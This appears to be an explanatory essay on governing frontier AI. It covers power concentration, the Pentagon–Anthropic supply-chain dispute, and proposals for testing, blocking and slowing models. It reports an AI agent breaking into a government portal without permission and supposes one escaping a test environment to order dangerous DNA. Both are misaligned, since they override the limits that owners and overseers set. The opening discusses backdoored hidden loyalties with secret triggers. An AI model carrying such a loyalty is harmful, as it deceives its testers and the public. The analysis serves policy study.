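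The main weakness of a plot to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system is that engineers would have to carry it out and keep it secret. If AI did most of the company's research, fewer people would have to know. Testers would have trouble finding the loyalty because they would need to guess what triggers it. No such case has come to light, and the plot would work only if the developer could make the loyalty survive retraining and work reliably in situations nobody had tested. The risk is serious mainly because a government might discover the loyalty too late.

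A government's leaders could do the same thing, and they would start with legal authority over the army. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as much as heads of companies. A strong state is therefore poor protection if its own leaders want the loyal models.

### Losing leverage gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Governments listen to citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, the government would need its citizens less, and elections alone might not be enough to keep it responsive. Companies and cultural institutions would also need people less, and these losses of influence would reinforce each other. For instance, voters with less money would have less political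 influence, and a less responsive government would do less to protect their incomes.

AI companies could gain power over the state if it came to depend on them for tax revenue. The US government gets about four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. Suppose wages fell so far that five AI companies paid 40 per cent of all federal revenue. The Treasury secretary would worry more about one of those companies cutting its investment than about a million angry voters. This already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments can ignore most of their citizens.

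A government could tax the companies' profits and give the money to citizens, but it would have to do so while it was still responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues also do not predict that company owners would end up in control, because competing businesses run largely by AI might leave their owners little control too. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that the public could stop ruling than to the claim that a company could rule.

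Voters still had plenty of leverage in November 2026. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres strongly influenced how more than half of them voted, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

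The clearest test so far of what happens when a developer refuses the state is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The terms for military use barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

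On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Dario Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

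Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The only written justification was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic hostile. Two days later, he emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could ban its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

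The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government on the second law on 25 September. That law's list of dangers includes someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something, with or without bad intentions, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On that reading, Anthropic could count as a risk because it trains restrictions into Claude, whatever its reasons. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

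The two rulings can coexist. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions about the other law (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while other agencies can use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

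### Two readings of the dispute

Many people saw a company trying to govern the military. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* gives the most careful version of this reading. She thinks the central question was who would interpret the restrictions. Terms such as "autonomous weapon" are vague, so deciding what they cover is a political judgment that democracies leave to legislatures, courts and commanders. If every supplier had its own definition, an operation that used two companies' models could comply with one company's terms and break the other's. A supplier that can withhold a critical system also has leverage even if it never does so.

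The best evidence for this reading is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. If an officer needed a company's permission during a missile attack, the company could veto the military's response. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court also worried that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

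Others thought the government was punishing a supplier for refusing its terms and saying so. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic could not switch Claude off mid-operation, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government eventually stopped claiming otherwise, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Meanwhile, the military used Claude in its operations against Iran, and other officials discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

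Each reading is partly right. The Pentagon's fear of what a developer might train into a model resembles the fear of hidden loyalties. Cutting off the developer's access after installation would not remove that risk, because the behaviour would already be in the model. But Anthropic's restrictions were openly written into its contract, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it. The Pentagon also had good reason to want a supplier that accepted its terms, but it could have ended the contract and found one without ordering thousands of contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

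In terms of power, the state mostly won the dispute. Anthropic's refusal limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, but other developers agreed to the terms Anthropic had refused. One developer can veto a military policy only if it has no serious rival, or if its rivals refuse too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but OpenAI itself signed a deal with the Pentagon. If all the leading developers had agreed on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to drop them, or rely on a weaker model.

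The punishment did not ruin Anthropic either. The company said the punishment had cost it billions of dollars in business, yet its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

### What the government can compel

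Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. This Korean War law, which Congress has extended many times, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. It also lets him control how companies distribute goods and services and require them to accept contracts, though governments have rarely used that part since the 1950s.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks the government's chances in court would depend on what it demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein finds the question close but thinks the Defense Production Act's broad wording slightly favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without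 its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result would look like a new product. The order might also violate the First Amendment if courts treated training as expression.

He adds that Hegseth only needed the threat to be credible. Anthropic refused anyway, but nobody can tell how many companies comply because they have heard another company threatened. Michael has since said that he would use export controls and other tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The government has not yet published its rulebook for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Companies that cannot read the rules have more reason to avoid offending the officials who apply them.

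Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia on 12 November after a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it directly. Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. The law gives the president no power to appoint a chief executive, but officials could have used it to push Nvidia into less profitable military work. An unnamed Pentagon official denied that these discussions took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

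The president got the chief executive he wanted, and few companies could have prevented that. He wanted Huang because he and the vice president thought Nvidia was vital to the economy and Huang was the person who could calm the markets. When a company matters that much, the government takes its wishes into account even if it makes no threats.

Rozenshtein blames the Pentagon dispute on Congress, which has never set rules for military AI. If a statute had said when the armed forces may use autonomous weapons or analyse Americans' data, Anthropic might not have wanted its own restrictions, and Hegseth would have had less to demand. Without such a law, Amodei and Michael traded drafts of the limits by email.

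## Who should hold which power

A law could specify in advance who makes decisions like the ones Amodei and Michael argued over, but whoever is best suited to hold one power may be a poor choice for another.

| Power | The developer itself | An industry body | A licensed examiner | A public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Knows the model best, but marks its own work | Pools knowledge, but leading members may write what suits them | Has reason to invent better tests, and easier ones | Has no commercial stake, but few experts |
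| Running tests | Quick, but the testers answer to managers | Cannot lose a client, but may go easy on its funders | Can lose a client by finding a fault | Needs skilled staff and full access |
| Demanding information | Already has it | Reaches only its members | Reaches only what a law or contract opens | Can compel everyone, and could misuse what it learns |
| Blocking a release | Can block only its own | Could block a member's rival | Has a fee at stake | Answers to voters, but could favour friends |
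| Punishing | Can punish only staff and customers | Can expel members, who may not mind | Can withdraw a certificate | Can fine and prosecute, or threaten to |
| Ordering a slowdown | Loses ground if it stops alone | Would be limiting competition among its members | Cannot reach beyond its clients | Cannot reach foreign developers |

### Writing and running the tests

The case for giving power to private bodies is strongest for testing, because a bad test does little harm until someone acts on it. Kevin Frazier's essay for the Cato Institute starts from this point and proposes that Congress charter several private bodies, each specialising in one danger and answering to the agency that already deals with it. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the government's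 AI testing office, would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the tests. Federal agencies would keep the power to compel disclosure, punish developers and stop releases, or would at least have to review such decisions promptly before they took effect.

Health officials who know about pathogens could question a biology tester more closely than a new AI agency could. A company that captured the biology body would not automatically control the cybersecurity one. Frazier also expects competing bodies to audit each other and expose those that are too lenient.

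The main difficulty is that one general-purpose model can fall within several agencies' areas. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment, breaks into a laboratory's computers and orders dangerous DNA. Each of the two bodies might reasonably think the other should have caught it. Frazier lists loss of control among the real risks, but no existing agency specialises in it. He also warns of forum shopping, in which a developer presents its model so that the most lenient body oversees it.

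His minimum standard would limit forum shopping only if CAISI knew where to set it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the severe-risk evaluations and audits in one proposed federal framework relied on methods that "do not yet exist". That is a good reason to let several bodies try different methods, since a single body could make the same mistake for every model. But until the methods improve, the minimum could require little more than good practice, such as keeping full logs and letting a second team repeat the tests.

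Someone also has to decide which models must be tested. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let an under secretary of commerce raise the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but apparently not lower it. Anthropic (2026) warns in its Advanced AI Framework that training a dangerous model may come to require less computing power. If a model well below the threshold could help make a pathogen in 2028, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it, while one official could exempt larger models without Congress.

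Under Australia's plan, the government's AI Safety Institute would assess frontier models and a separate regulator would impose penalties. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the regulator on 10 November 2026, and it would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The companies would have to keep models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new rules, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Many details are undecided, including which companies the law would cover. In July the government planned to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*.

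The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, objected that the plan did not say who would do the work. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Britain has shown that a state can hire such people. Its AI institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in November 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). If it examined ten models a year, it could assign about ten people to each, enough to examine the model seriously but not to keep staff permanently in every company.

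A country with fewer experts could let private examiners run most tests and have its own staff repeat a random sample, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Under Anthropic's framework, independent evaluators would also do the work at first, and agencies could rate them and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. A government team might eventually replace the evaluators. Each evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and could criticise the developer freely, as long as it kept confidential information secret.

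### Demanding information

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics without permission. OpenAI told the government in September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The portal held no sensitive personal data, but the government could not judge the danger until it knew about the break-in. Only a law can force a company to report a break-in it would rather keep quiet, so the power to require reports has to start with the state.

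The state can lend examiners the power to compel access to information. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give their examiner unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the attorney general could sue one that refused. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put an evaluation programme in the Energy Department (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*) and require developers to disclose information about their systems (MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, 2025). The department already guards nuclear secrets, so it has experience protecting material that spies want.

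An official could abuse these demands to harass a critic or read customers' conversations. The law could therefore list the kinds of record an agency may demand and require a judge's approval for anything else. It also has to address companies' fear of incriminating themselves, because if an agency could use every voluntary report as evidence for a fine, lawyers would advise their clients to report as little as possible. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended wider "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use voluntary disclosures against the company that made them. These protections should cover only the report, so that a regulator could still punish the company for the conduct it reported, using evidence found elsewhere.

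### Blocking a release

A public agency should have the power to block a model, because the company that built it has too much at stake to be the only one with that power, and an outside examiner may want the company's business next year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes such an agency in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelled on the FAA, which certifies aircraft. Models above a size threshold would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could be officials or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

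In an essay published on 10 June 2026, he argued that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and he asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later the government took two of Anthropic's models offline without publishing its evidence, the kind of decision he had warned about.

The FAA is an awkward model, since it approved the 737 MAX largely on Boeing's word. David Sacks raised a different objection, that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But speed matters more in AI than in most of them. If a developer's lead over its rivals lasts four months, a two-month review uses up half of it.

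In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a bill in Congress. The bill resembles Amodei's proposal in outline, but it would make blocking a model much harder.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Independent; government to explore licensing | Commerce Department licenses them | Register with the Commerce Department; no licence |
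| Who halts a model | An agency, directly or through a court | Secretary of commerce, with later review by a court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Danger required | Significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk, with the same figures |
| Internal use | Developers report the risks | Secretary can halt it | Judge can halt it |
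| State safety laws | Give way only to an equally strong federal law | Give way on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Give way on the same subjects |

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public from leaving the model in use. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, questioned whether the bill met Anthropic's own condition for overriding state laws.

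Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" in a reaction quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He preferred its rules on examiners' access to those in the FRONTIER Act. He also understood why someone might weaken the emergency powers, since a president who disliked a developer could easily abuse them. But he thought that without licences, examiners would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

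Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He promised to revise the part on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the 50-death threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. To use the power, officials would therefore have to convince a judge that an unprecedented disaster was close.

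Cimino defended the requirement to go to court because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz replies that officials must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone. Suppose a two-week halt would cost a developer $500 million, and the model had a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage during those two weeks. The expected damage is $1 billion, so halting first would be right even though the disaster would probably not have happened. A judge looking for an imminent danger might refuse to order the halt.

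The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act first, but it would keep judges out for too long. If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 June and the developer applied for a hearing on 5 June, the department would have until 5 July to decide. Until the secretary made the order final, courts could hear only a claim that the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The provisional order could last up to 45 days, longer than the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. A better law would let the secretary halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge upheld it. Anthropic's framework lists a similar option, which the leaked bill seems to have dropped.

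Both bills also create a monopoly. The FRONTIER Act would bar everyone in the federal government except the secretary, including the president, from limiting a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make an improvised order like June's harder to issue, though officials might cite another ground, such as spying. But if the secretary wanted to protect a friend's company, nobody else in the federal government could use that ground to stop its model, and a company trying to buy protection would know to approach the secretary.

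### Punishing

An examiner can report a violation, but a court should set the penalty, since an agency that both investigates and fines has more to trade for favours. The size of the penalty matters too. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. Anthropic's revenue in May was about $129 million a day, so even the maximum fine would take less than 1 per cent of it. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. Anthropic's framework would instead scale fines with global revenue. That would deter large companies better, but the threat of a larger fine would also give a corrupt official more to bargain with.

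Australia is considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026). It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, so the offence suits cases where AI agents cause harm while acting on their own. But "reasonable steps" means little until someone writes standards for testing and containment.

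A government can also back down from regulating AI. In December 2025, the same Australian government paused work on ten mandatory guardrails for AI, as business had wanted, according to *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025). It resumed work on mandatory rules after OpenAI's agent broke into a government website.

### Ordering a slowdown

No plan yet sets out in detail who could slow the whole industry. To do so under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to find that each developer's model posed an imminent danger, but the usual argument for a slowdown is that nobody can yet tell how dangerous the next models will be. Cimino said Anthropic would explore in the coming months how the government could adjust the industry's pace.

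Developers cannot be trusted to design a slowdown because its form would determine which of them wins. If everyone stopped training new models, the leader would keep its lead. If the rule instead barred anyone from exceeding the largest training run so far, the others could catch up. A legislature should therefore choose the form of a slowdown and the conditions for it in advance, and an agency should decide only whether the conditions have been met.

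American law would not bind Chinese developers. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). He told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI.

The strongest objection to a government-ordered slowdown is that the government could exempt itself. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk already excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If commercial developers had to stop while a military project continued, a few officials could end up with sole access to the most capable AI, which is one of the routes to a coup. A slowdown would have to apply to the government's own projects, and someone outside the executive would have to be able to check them.

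### Public ownership

Public ownership would remove the private profit behind many of these problems. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose it only if the companies fail financially. They would turn the companies' research into something like national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities. Congress would oversee the laboratories, and staff would earn civil-service pay. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

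Investors have not abandoned Anthropic, as its stock market debut in November showed. The proposal also has two problems that a market crash would not solve. First, the government would regulate its own product. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because of that conflict. Second, civil-service pay would drive many researchers to the remaining private companies, and the public laboratory could soon fall behind them. A smaller public laboratory, built alongside the companies, would avoid a takeover and could train the testers that governments lack.

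The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that formal nationalisation is unlikely without a crisis. It predicts "soft nationalization", in which companies stay private but give the government early access, reports and priority in emergencies. It also mentions President Trump's interest in the government owning shares in the leading developers. Combining the two could be the worst arrangement, because the government could lose money by blocking a model to protect the public. If it owned a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, and blocking a model cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the government's stake would lose $5 billion in value.

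### Safeguards that would change the answer

The powers a body could safely hold depend on who appoints its leaders. An industry-funded body could write the tests that developers must take if its board were publicly appointed, but it should only give advice if its members chose the board. Public appointment can also concentrate power. An earlier House draft would have let the secretary of commerce appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security and could overrule that person on whether to block a model. If one seat on a nine-member board came open each year, a president could appoint only four members in a four-year term, provided the president could not dismiss the others.

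Giving the blocking power to a single official would be safer if the records were open. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days. But it does not seem to require the secretary to explain a decision not to act on an examiner's warning, and a corrupt secretary would most want to hide such decisions. The department could publish them after a delay, with dangerous details removed. Examiners' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would depend on copies redacted by developers, although officials could challenge excessive redactions.

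Limiting staff moves to the industry would make it safer to give an agency more of the testing, but could also worsen its shortage of experts. One answer is to pay departing testers to stay away from the companies they examined. If 20 testers left each year and the government paid each of them $500,000 a year for two years, it would spend $20 million a year from the second year on, much less than a developer could gain from one favorable report.

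Appeals usually protect only the developer, so a state attorney general could be allowed to ask a federal judge to halt a model if the secretary ignored a warning about it. The FRONTIER Act would already let state attorneys general sign up to receive examiners' referrals, so some would have the evidence. Small developers may also need help with their appeals. Amodei suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case.

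An expiry date on an order protects the public because an official who wants to keep a model offline has to justify the order again. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on final orders would work this way. An expiry date on the whole law is riskier. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and 41 senators could usually block the renewal.
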